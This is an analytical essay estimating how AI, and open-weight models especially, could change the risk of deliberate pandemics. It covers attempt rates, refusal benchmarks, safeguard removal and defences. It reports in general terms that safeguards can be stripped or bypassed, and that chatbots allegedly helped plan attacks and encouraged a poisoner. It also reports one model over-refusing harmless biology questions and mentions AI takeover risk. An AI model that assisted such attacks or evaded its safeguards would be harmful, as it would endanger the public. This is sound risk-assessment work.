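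OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a routine laboratory protocol 79 times as efficient. An improved protocol is useful mainly to people who can carry it out, so this result is better evidence that AI helps biologists than that it helps novices.

Developers have begun to test whether models could run longer projects. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to complete several weeks of laboratory work on three harmless organisms without further guidance. It had to operate instruments, interpret data and recover from mistakes. The simulated facility was advanced and well resourced, and OpenAI had not yet decided what result would be a cause for concern. A simulation can include only the difficulties its designers know about, whereas Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's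 argument is largely about difficulties that scientists have never put into words.

### Buying skill

A person without laboratory skill may try to pay for it. Contract laboratories do work for customers, and cloud laboratories let customers send instructions to machines. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a test of knowledge that could help people cause harm, cites progress in automation and outsourcing as a reason to doubt that the existing bottlenecks will last.

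Laboratories can limit this route by asking who a customer is and what the work is for, and by refusing jobs. Staff may also notice something suspicious after accepting an order, because people still prepare and load materials even in a laboratory as automated as Ginkgo's. Buying help also creates records and witnesses. These protections work whether the customer has used a closed model, an open-weight model or no model at all, but they depend on how carefully each provider checks.

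Righetti's model can illustrate how much the checks might matter. Suppose paid services raised science graduates' chance of laboratory success from 1 per cent to the 20 per cent he assigns to biologists. The annual risk would rise from 0.15 to about 0.75 per cent, and the ten-year risk from 1.5 to about 7 per cent. If checks turned away nine in ten of these customers, who then had to rely on their own skill, the annual risk would rise only to about 0.21 per cent. The nine-in-ten figure is invented, and a real check could do much better or worse.

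### How quickly might the barrier weaken?

Several reviewers of the evidence think bench work is still hard for AI to help with. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, emphasises muscle memory and sense memory, which people acquire from mentors and which current AI training methods do not capture. The University of Cambridge calls the move from design to the physical world "a significant pinch point", because someone still has to physically test and revise each design. It adds that the value of AI depends on the stage of the work and the existing skills of the people involved.

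The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed also expect slow change. They predict that novices with AI will succeed only about twice as often in a 2030 repeat as in the 2025 trial. In Righetti's model, if the laboratory success rate of everyone without a biology doctorate doubled and nothing else changed, the annual risk would rise from 0.15 to about 0.19 per cent.

Such forecasts have been too high for novices in the laboratory and too low for models on written tests. The prediction for 2030 also covers only novices working alone for eight weeks in an ordinary laboratory, not trained biologists, people who persist for a year or anyone who can pay for skilled or robotic help. It ends less than halfway through the decade that began in 2026.

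## How many people would try, and how often?

Laboratory skill adds to the annual risk only when somebody tries to use it for harm. Researchers can measure skill in a trial, but they have to infer the rate of attempts from history, other kinds of violence and judgement. The rate of attempts is therefore the least measured term in any estimate of this risk.

### The historical record

*Bioterrorism* (Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone, 2022) counts 33 biological attacks between 1970 and 2019 in the Global Terrorism Database, which catalogues attacks by non-state actors. They made up 0.02 per cent of all the attacks in the database, killed nine people and injured 806. Anthrax was the most common agent. A single person is suspected of most of the American attacks, so there were far fewer attackers than attacks.

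Two events account for most of the casualties. The anthrax letters of 2001 caused five of the nine deaths. In 1984, somebody contaminated salad bars at ten Oregon restaurants with salmonella, which made 751 people ill according to *October 7th 2023 mass casualty incident in southern Israel*, a paper on emergency medicine. Those illnesses make up 93 per cent of all the injuries.

Other counts differ because they use other definitions. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* counts 38 biological events in the same database over the same years. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, only one of which caused deaths, and 24 biocrimes between 1990 and 2015. It notes that many such events are hoaxes or threats. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* lists 123 events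 involving biological agents between 1990 and 2020, with ricin the most common. The Global Terrorism Database excludes personal disputes, state violence and crime for profit, according to Our World in Data's *Number of terrorist attacks* (2023). A poisoning within a family would therefore not appear in it.

Hardly any of these people were trying to start an epidemic, and the agents they used most could not have caused one. Anthrax very rarely passes between people, and ricin is a toxin, which cannot spread at all. For Righetti, the researcher Rose Hadshar reviewed past cases and judged who would have pursued a pandemic agent if that had been feasible. She found one strong case since 1970, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones, including al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Tin and colleagues mention that extremist groups have more recently tried to incite people to spread COVID-19 on purpose. Contagion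 evidently doesn't deter everyone, although spreading a virus that is already circulating takes no laboratory work.

### What an almost empty record can show

No terrorist started an epidemic in those 50 years, but even a record that long is weak evidence of a low rate. If such epidemics happen at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *N* years is *e*^(−*rN*). That chance falls to 5 per cent when *rN* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. At any rate above 3/*N*, the chance of at least one epidemic would have been more than 95 per cent, so 3/*N* is the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate.

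With 50 years without an epidemic, the upper bound is 0.06 epidemics a year, or one about every 17 years. At that rate, the ten-year risk would be 45 per cent. Righetti's annual figure for today, 0.15 per cent, is about 40 times lower, and the record is compatible with both. It would take 2,000 years without an epidemic to bring the bound down to his figure.

People try to cause epidemics more often than they succeed, but counting attempts still gives only a rough estimate of how often they occur. If there were two serious attempts in the past 30 years, the 95 per cent interval for the rate would run from 0.008 to 0.24 a year, a 30-fold range, even assuming a constant rate and a complete record.

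*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". It proposes that risk analysts counter this habit by systematically writing and refining scenarios of catastrophes that have never happened. These scenarios can reveal kinds of attack that nobody had thought of, but they don't include frequencies, so the attempt rate remains about as uncertain as before.

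### Estimating intent from other kinds of violence

Righetti defines the attempt rate as the share of people who, in a given year, would put at least a month of serious effort into causing an epidemic with a virus. Since he has almost no direct cases, he asks whether such attempts would be more or less common than rare acts that people have counted.

| Comparison | Rate per person per year | Righetti's judgement |
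|---|---|---|
| Science graduates who sought biological agents other than toxins, 1993–2024 | 1 in 100 million | Roughly right |
| Science graduates who might have sought a pandemic agent, 1970–2024 | 1 in 450 million | True rate is probably higher |
| Plots to assassinate a US president since the Second World War | 1 in 400 million | Close to his best guess |
| Public mass shootings in the United States, 1976–2018 | 1 in 66 million | At least ten times too common |
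| Airline pilots who deliberately crashed, 1970–2024 | 1 in 3 million | At least ten times too common |

The first row shows the method. A database lists 13 individuals who sought biological agents other than toxins over about 30 years. About half of those whose education is known had a degree, and applying that share to all 13 gives 6.5 people. Dividing by 21 million science graduates and by 30 years gives about one person per 100 million graduates per year.

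Righetti's second method starts with people's beliefs. He estimates that 450,000 Americans hold apocalyptic, misanthropic or radical environmental views whose extreme versions could justify an epidemic, a figure based largely on comparing the sizes of online communities. He then assumes that a small fraction support the extreme version, that between one in 6,000 and one in 600,000 of those act violently in a given year, and that 10 to 50 per cent of the violent ones would choose to start a pandemic. The median result is one attempt by an American adult every ten years. He thinks this rate is too low because the method misses people without an ideology.

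Averaging the two methods, his appendix concludes that one person in a billion would make a serious attempt in a given year, with a range from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. Among 20 million science graduates, that is one attempt every 50 years. (Righetti writes 25, which appears to be a slip.)

The main text of his report uses a much higher rate for science graduates, 0.03 per million, or one in 33 million. Part of this 30-fold gap seems to come from arithmetic errors. The main text counts 32 assassination plots over 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million. But 175 million adults over nearly 80 years make almost 14 billion person-years, and 400 million is the number of person-years per plot. It also divides two attempts in 30 years by 200 million person-years, but 20 million graduates over 30 years make 600 million. With both errors corrected, each comparison gives about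 0.003 per million, a tenth of the rate he uses.

The higher rate could still be right if most attempts never become public. Police may foil a plot without announcing it, and some people give up. For ricin in the United States, public incidents suggest 0.3 attempts a year, while some experts told Righetti that the true number of people intending an attempt was above ten a year, more than 30 times as many. An undercount of that size would account for the whole gap. But ricin is a poor guide to viruses because it takes far less skill to make, so it probably attracts more people who are not very serious.

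A second check makes the higher rate look doubtful. Righetti's main rates, applied to everyone in his three groups, imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, mostly by people with no scientific training who would almost certainly fail. That would be nearly 80 attempts to cause an epidemic over 30 years, but the database lists 13 people who sought any biological agent other than a toxin.

The choice between the two rates matters more for future risk with capable AI than for today's risk. If people without a biology doctorate try 30 times less often than the main text assumes, today's annual risk falls only from 0.15 to 0.12 per cent, because biologists contribute most of it. With advanced AI help, the same change lowers the annual risk at the central values from 1.1 to 0.26 per cent, and the ten-year risk from about 11 per cent to under 3. If biologists also try 30 times less often, the annual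 risk with AI help is about 0.04 per cent. Reviewers did not settle which rate is right, and the median superforecaster on Righetti's panel put the range for science graduates about three times higher than he did.

### Doubling the number who try

Estimated annual risk rises in proportion to the number of attempts. If the share of each group who try doubled, Righetti's estimate of today's annual risk would rise from 0.15 to 0.3 per cent, and the ten-year risk from 1.5 to 3.0 per cent, even if no AI model made anybody more capable. The same doubling would raise his estimate with advanced AI help from 1.05 to 2.1 per cent a year, and the ten-year risk from 10 to 19 per cent.

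This holds only if the newcomers are as capable as the people who would have tried anyway. Using Righetti's central values for today, an attempt by a trained biologist has a 2.6 per cent chance of causing an epidemic, compared with about 0.053 per cent for an attempt by a science graduate. One more attempt by a biologist therefore adds about as much risk as 50 more by graduates. Advanced AI help would reduce that ratio to about nine.

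Righetti assumes that willingness to try rises as the task gets easier, because people weigh effort against the chance of success. He compares someone who expects a year of work and a 1 per cent chance of success with someone who expects three months and 20 per cent. The first person faces 100 years of work per expected success and the second 15 months. Compared with that difference, his assumption that willingness doubles among people without a doctorate in biology is modest, but he has no data on how strongly potential attackers respond to better odds.

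He also shows how the two effects combine. Raising the laboratory success rate of science graduates to 10 per cent alone leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising the share who try to one in a million alone leaves them below 33,000. Doing both brings them above 100,000 a year.

People's beliefs about AI may affect the number of attempts as much as its actual capabilities do. Exaggerated claims could lead more people to try without improving anyone's chance of success, and evidence that novices still fail might discourage some of them from trying.

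### Why so few people try

David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that there is so little terrorism because most people don't want to do it: "They're busy." The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, and almost none of the recipients have ever carried out an attack.

Most violent people have better ways to get what they want than starting an epidemic. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists have historically favoured technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. A bomb or a gun fits that description much better than a virus. Many attackers also have particular victims in mind, and an epidemic can't be aimed at them. In 2020, a woman in Quebec made ricin at home and posted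 it to Donald Trump and eight Texas law enforcement officials, according to The BayNet's *Foreign National Pleads Guilty To Mailing Ricin To President Trump In 2020*.

An epidemic would also reach the attacker's own side. Movements that claim to defend a community therefore have a strong reason to avoid contagious agents, and better AI does not remove it. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, neither of which spreads through a population.

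The historical rate of attempts is least informative about people who want general destruction, because difficulty may have stopped them. Righetti lists doomsday cults, people who think humanity should stop reproducing, and the most extreme environmentalists. He suggests that Aum Shinrikyo and Ted Kaczynski, the American mail bomber, might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been more accessible to them. Such people are very rare, but if difficulty did stop them, AI that reduced it would lead to attempts that the historical rate does not reflect.

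### Waves, imitation and encouragement

Terrorism comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 a year in the 2010s, and people inspired from afar with no link to a group carried out about half of them. Chemical attacks have varied even more. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* counts 32 in 2016 and only three to five a year by 2020–2021. Annual risks are therefore unlikely to stay level for ten years. If the attempt rate tripled for three years out of ten, the sum of the annual risks would rise by 60 per cent.

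Publicity about one biological attack could prompt others. Righetti cites studies suggesting that news coverage of suicides and public shootings leads to more of them. It is unclear how far this applies to biological attacks, because a person can imitate a shooting within days, while a virus would take months of work, during which the impulse may fade. As a rough test, COVID-19 does not seem to have made biological weapons more prominent for Islamic State or al-Qaeda. But lone attackers may have reacted differently, and a deliberate attack would be a more direct example to copy than a natural pandemic.

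Chatbots might also affect motives. A person with a grievance can now discuss it for hours with a system that tends to agree. Friends and accomplices sometimes object or go to the police. A chatbot may do neither, although a developer that monitors its service can report a user. No study measures how often such conversations turn a grievance into a plan. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI will matter greatly for propaganda and recruitment, which could give more people a motive. It describes the overall effect on terrorism as "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

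### Lone attackers, groups and states

AI would probably make the most difference to lone attackers, because they have nobody else to supply missing knowledge. They also have fewer allies to protect from an epidemic and no superiors to veto the plan. But they have little money and often give up, so if more of them tried, most of the additional attempts could fail.

Groups can divide the work and survive the loss of a member. Broekaret and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, argue that tools that make planning easier especially help decentralised movements such as al-Qaeda and Islamic State, and the people they inspire. Yet analysts quoted in Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) consider the global jihadist movement too fractured to mount another operation as sophisticated as the 9/11 attacks. A small apocalyptic group with trained biologists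 would worry a forecaster more, because each of its attempts would be much more likely to succeed. Righetti's model covers at most five people acting together, so it excludes such a group if it has more than five members.

States already employ biologists and own laboratories, and the Soviet Union built its biological weapons without AI. Better models might speed up a state's research, but whether the state uses a weapon depends on war, fear of retaliation and the danger to its own population. Multiplying a population by a rate of radicalization can't estimate how often states would attack, and estimates for lone attackers don't apply to them.

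### Known cases involving AI

The best-documented cases of violent people consulting chatbots involve ordinary weapons. Officials said the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. In May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) reports that investigators found records of his conversations about explosives with an AI program.

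Righetti cites the Palm Springs case when he discusses ideologies that might motivate someone to start an epidemic. The case supports his worry about motive, since a man drawn to such an ideology turned to AI, but the man then chose a car bomb, which supports the sceptics.

In April 2026, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI is responsible for a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. He alleges that ChatGPT advised the gunman. OpenAI denies responsibility and says it gave police information about an account believed to be the gunman's, according to Broadband Breakfast's *ChatGPT Allegedly Advised Florida Gunman Where and When to Shoot Last Year* (2026).

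A poisoning case comes closer to chemical or biological weapons. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* describes a lawsuit in which a man claims that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him and encouraged her distrust of him. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence. OpenAI says it banned the user and gave information to the police. If the man's claims are true, ChatGPT encouraged a motive as well as supplying information, but the intended victim was one person.

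These cases show that some people planning violence consult chatbots, which makes it likely that somebody planning a biological attack would too. They cannot show how often this happens, because police, developers and lawyers decide which cases become public, and a person who asks a few questions and gives up usually leaves no public trace. The cases so far fit Breaking Defense's (2026) argument that AI companies should treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical and biological ones.

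### Predictions that could fail

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a first major attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how that attack may happen, whether it is cyber, biological or chemical. Publishing them in advance makes it harder to claim after an attack that everyone had expected it. But the predictions can be tested only if an attack happens, and they don't cover how likely one is. If the first major attack were a cyberattack, it would also provide little evidence about how often people attempt biological ones.

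Estimates of the attempt rate can be tested without waiting for a catastrophe. Righetti's main rates imply about 26 serious attempts to cause an epidemic in the next ten years, while the rate in his appendix implies about two. If one attempt in ten came to light through an arrest, a trial or a developer's report, the chance that none would surface in a decade would be about 7 per cent under the higher rates and about 80 per cent under the lower one. Even a handful of confirmed attempts would therefore be strong evidence for the higher rates, provided governments and AI companies published what they found.

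## What changes when model weights are public?

A company can report a suspicious user, as OpenAI says it did in the alleged poisoning case, only if it can see what that user is doing. The developer of an open-weight model has no record of what people do with it on their own machines. If potential attackers move to open models, a year without reported attempts becomes weaker evidence that nobody is making them.

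Publication is also permanent, so the capability open to an attacker in any year is that of the best model released up to then. If *c*₁ is the capability of the best model published in the first year, *c*₂ in the second, and so on:

capability available in year *t* = the highest of *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₜ

This figure can rise but not fall. It may understate the change, because cheaper computers and better software tools make old models more useful. The annual risk could still fall if defences improved or fewer people attempted misuse, but not because the available models got worse.

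A single release is enough to raise the level for good, so restraint has to hold everywhere and in every year. Suppose that five developers can build a model above some dangerous level, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of publishing it in a given year. The chance that nobody publishes is 59 per cent in the first year, 21 per cent over three years and about 0.5 per cent over ten. (The numbers are invented, and real developers watch each other, so their decisions are not independent.)

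### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its general capability index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had estimated the lag at around three months, according to its *Open-weight models*.

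Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and roughly matched GPT-5.2, a closed model from six months earlier. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results from public and private tests and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a lag measured at four months on public tests could be closer to eight.

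No one appears to have published a specific number of months by which open-weight models lag behind the frontier in biology. For computer security, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. The closest evidence for biology is from the non-profit SaferAI, which found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both security and biology tasks, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

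Any of these lags is short compared with a decade, so it is useful mainly as time to prepare. Suppose that closed models already gave the help assumed in Righetti's higher scenario, that their safeguards stopped all misuse, and that open models reached the same level four months later. The annual risk would be 0.15 per cent for four months and 1.05 per cent afterwards, giving a ten-year risk of 9.7 per cent. The ten-year risk would be 10.0 per cent if open models had matched closed models from the start, 9.2 per cent if they lagged by a year, and 1.5 per cent if they never caught up.

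An attacker also needs a computer that can run the model. The largest open models need expensive servers, which people can rent. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

### Which models refuse?

Open and closed models differ more in their safeguards than in their capabilities. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models from ten developers on 542 questions, asking each model every question ten times. Specialists with doctorates wrote the questions. 398 covered dangerous or dual-use biology, which the specialists thought a model should refuse to discuss with the general public. The other 144 covered harmless biology or general facts about risky topics, which they thought it should answer.

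Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model, refused 96.4 per cent of the dangerous questions, the highest rate of any model tested. The highest rate among open-weight models was 47.1 per cent, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Marshall and colleagues retested four of the closed models in July 2026, a few weeks after the first test.

| Model | Weights | Dangerous questions refused, first test | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
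| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 47.1% | not retested |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 33.4% | not retested |

Gemini's rise shows how a developer can tighten the safeguards on a closed model. Google's service began blocking many of the questions before they were answered, and the change applied immediately to everyone who used the model through that service. Over the same period, GPT-5.5 and Grok became more permissive. Keeping a model closed lets its developer control the safeguards, which includes being able to loosen them.

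Models with strict refusals can also refuse harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 per cent of the harmless questions, while most models answered more than 98 per cent. The harmless questions it refused were mostly close to dangerous subjects, so a virologist would encounter these refusals more often than a school pupil would.

A person who gets a refusal from one model can turn to another. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that the least restrictive model in the study answered 95 per cent of the dangerous questions by itself, and that adding five more models raised the total only to 97.5 per cent. It concludes that even the best closed safeguards offer little practical security while capable and permissive open models are freely available.

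That conclusion applies to capable models, but Marshall and colleagues recorded only whether a model answered, not whether the answer was right. Many of the permissive models were old or small, and a weak model's answers may be of little use to a novice who cannot spot the errors. GLM-5.2 is more worrying because it is both capable and permissive. CAISI also found that it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. SaferAI reported that it refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it was given. The three tests used different questions, so their refusal rates are not comparable, but all three found GLM-5.2 permissive.

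Published refusal rates are a poor guide to what a determined user could get from an open model. In its 2026 tests, RAND found that open-weight models came close to frontier models in capability and that removing their safeguards was easy and cheap. Refusals may still deter someone acting on impulse. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the developers of closed models can fix such flaws for every user.

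Developers can't correct a mistake after publishing a model's weights, so careful testing beforehand matters more for open models. Such testing seems to be rare. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, RAND, 2026) reviewed how developers had tested 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four of the paper's proposed criteria for such models, and most met none. In most cases, then, the developer made a permanent decision without the kind of evidence that Paskov and colleagues consider appropriate, although this does not show that the other 36 families are dangerous.

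### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI took the unusual step of testing what an adversary could do with gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that testing whether a released model refuses dangerous requests is a poor measure of its risk, because attackers can modify the model. They therefore trained a private copy of gpt-oss-120b to refuse almost nothing and to be as good at biology as they could make it. They assumed a skilled adversary who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

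They compared this copy with OpenAI's closed o3 model and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The copy beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was good at written questions but fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four tests from SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with web access. On most of OpenAI's tests, at least one existing open-weight model already did about as well as the released version of gpt-oss.

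OpenAI used these results to judge *marginal risk*, meaning how much a release adds to what malicious users can already do with existing technology. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added little, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They may have overstated how much it added, since they did not give the other open models the same extra training. However, OpenAI was judging its own product.

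The finding that gpt-oss did no better than o3 soon became outdated as a guide to what open models can do. It was reassuring because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. On Epoch AI's index, o3 scores 147.3, while the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6. The uncertainty ranges overlap and the index measures general ability, but open models have now reached about o3's level on that measure.

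The SecureBio results are less reassuring than OpenAI's conclusion. o3, the closed model in the comparison, had met the condition under which the FRI experts put the annual risk at 1.5 per cent. Less than four months after o3's release, a model with public weights could, with extra training, score about as well as o3 across a set of tests that included virology troubleshooting.

### How small steps add up

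Developers who judge marginal risk compare each new model with those already available, so every release raises the baseline for the next. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) finds that Code World Model performed at or below the level of similar open models, including gpt-oss-120b, and that publishing it was therefore unlikely to increase catastrophic risk. This reasoning is sensible for a model that adds nothing new, but it can also justify a long series of releases that each add a little risk.

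Epoch AI's index shows how small advances can add up. Qwen3-235B scored 145.8 in July 2025, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 at 146.5 in December, Kimi K2.5 at 148.2 in January 2026 and Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 in April. Each later score lies within the uncertainty range of the one before it, so each developer could fairly have called its model a marginal advance. The total gain over those nine months was 5.8 points, nearly three-quarters of the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

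If each release raised the annual risk by 10% over its level just before that release, twenty releases would multiply the risk by 6.7. That is almost as large as the increase from Righetti's estimate for today to the estimate for a world with advanced AI help. At two releases a year, it would take ten years. No single release would have raised the risk much, and a developer who held back would have changed little, because another model nearly as good would have appeared soon anyway.

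Developers could avoid this trap by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model of January 2025 or the internet alone. This would show the total increase in risk as well as the increase from the latest model. It would not settle which developer should stop, since the one that crosses a limit may have added no more risk than the others.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

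If people can strip refusals from a published model, its developer could instead try to limit the dangerous knowledge it contains, for example by removing texts about biological threats from the training data.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, filtering material on biological threats out of the data for some of them. The filtered models knew little about the subject but were otherwise about as capable as the rest. They also resisted relearning it when the researchers trained them further on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such material, and were more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after training. However, these models were much smaller than gpt-oss-120b, and a larger model might infer more of the missing knowledge from the biology left in its training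 data.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered out hazardous material and also cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same cut. This is consistent with the results of O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove the relevant texts altogether, because a model trained on fifty copies of a fact instead of a hundred will probably still learn it.

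The main limit of filtering is that a model can help someone find information it doesn't know itself. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example by a search tool. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that human experts search the web better than novices do, so a model that knows little about a subject may also be worse at searching for it. Apparently no one has tested this directly in large models. If it is true, filtering would keep some of its value even when the model is online.

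Over a decade, how well filtering works also depends on what other developers do. Published models remain available, so filtering a new model protects people only to the extent that the unfiltered version would have been more useful to an attacker than any model already public. Filtering would slow the growth of open models' biological capabilities if every leading developer did it, but it might achieve very little if even one did not.

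### The case for openness

People who defend open weights usually point first to the benefits for other users. Guerra, who led RAND's tests, calls open-weight models a central part of AI research and says they let organisations run their own systems without relying on another company. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that users can keep their data private, adapt a model to a particular task and pay only for computing. They can also keep using the same model without the supplier changing it. That permanence worries biosecurity researchers, but it is useful to a hospital or laboratory that has built its work around a model.

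The economic benefits of public weights are plausible but poorly measured. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, says open-weight models widen access and enable new research. It finds few studies of their economic effects and bases its case for a benefit on related work, including an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2 per cent to countries' GDP in the long run. That figure covers all open-source software, so the share due to advanced AI models could be far smaller.

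Defenders of openness also argue that it protects people. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models after the safeguards of closed American models blocked its requests for help. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public, but argued that an open world also needs an "open shield". Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, told reporters that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, because attackers can change tactics within a week and hospitals can't adapt that fast.

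The episode is good evidence that strict safeguards can hinder defenders, but it is weaker evidence about biology. A programmer can distribute a software fix to millions of computers in a day, whereas a vaccine has to go through trials and manufacturing before anyone can receive it. Open models may well help researchers develop vaccines, but so can closed models with special access for verified scientists. The advantage of openness for biological defence is therefore the additional work by people who could not get or afford that access, and nobody seems to have measured it.

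### Greenblatt's trade-off

In 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated the effect of publishing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He put it at about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if all such models were closed and well protected. Most of those deaths would come from a small chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19. He still thought that publishing the models might do more good than harm.

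Greenblatt took COVID-19 to have killed about 30 million people and thought open models would raise the annual chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean an average of 30,000 more deaths a year, so his estimate of 100,000 requires either an increase of about 0.33 points or some pandemics much worse than COVID-19. He calls the estimate quite uncertain and stresses that it depends on how many reasonably competent people would try. His estimate is about twice the increase in average deaths implied by Righetti's two scenarios.

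On these numbers alone, Greenblatt thinks publishing the weights would be harmful. Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, he puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and he doubts that open weights would add that much economic benefit over offering the same model as a closed service.

Greenblatt argues that open weights are probably a net benefit because they could reduce the risk that extremely powerful AI systems will later take control from humans. He puts that risk at roughly 30 per cent. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies examine and modify capable models, which could help them learn to make later ones safe. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt thinks that even a modest reduction in the risk of AI takeover would probably outweigh the deaths from biological attacks.

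Greenblatt estimates that AI takeover and other causes will kill perhaps 20 per cent of people in expectation, or about 1.6 billion. If open models caused 100,000 deaths a year for ten years, publishing them would have to lower that toll by only 0.06 per cent to prevent as many deaths as it caused. Readers who accept his estimate of the later danger will find a reduction that small easy to believe, but no study could detect it. The argument therefore depends on an untestable assumption that open models reduce the later danger, and Greenblatt concedes that they might increase it by helping more people build powerful systems.

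Whether the benefits of open weights outweigh the expected deaths also depends on what happens after the decade. If AI stays well short of transforming the world for ten years, the expected deaths accumulate throughout, while the benefit of safety research arrives only if much more powerful systems eventually follow. A longer wait gives safety researchers more time to use the open models, but the later years of research may add less than the first. If powerful systems never arrive, the remaining benefits are mostly the economic and scientific ones that Greenblatt considers too small.

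He does not campaign for releasing such models, and says a company that released one on its own authority would be taking an aggressive step. But he thinks people worried mainly about AI takeover should not campaign against releases at this level. He thinks companies should at least press for better synthesis screening and filter out dangerous virology data, and guesses that the filtering might cut the risk to a half or a third of what it would otherwise be. He would probably oppose open weights for models that could greatly speed up AI research or the development of new biological weapons. He says the benefits of openness would be much smaller if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their closed models.

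## How far can defences lower the annual risk?

Nobody can recall published weights, so defences over a decade must include some that still work when a model refuses no requests. *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, 2026) proposes nine measures. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one widens the checks on buyers of biological materials. Two are meant to detect misuse during preparation, by monitoring how people use models and by sharing warning signs between companies and governments. The other three are early warning of outbreaks, rapid response, and attribution (finding out who carried out an attack).

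Guerra, who led the work, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that the strategy is aimed at events at least ten times as large as COVID-19. She puts confirmed COVID-19 deaths at about 7 million, so such an event would kill at least about 70 million people, 700 times the threshold in the FRI surveys. Most of the measures would also hinder smaller attacks.

RAND expects controls on information and materials to hinder a lone attacker with few resources. A state or a wealthy group can probably get around those controls, so RAND suggests deterring them by making an attack more expensive and more likely to be traced.

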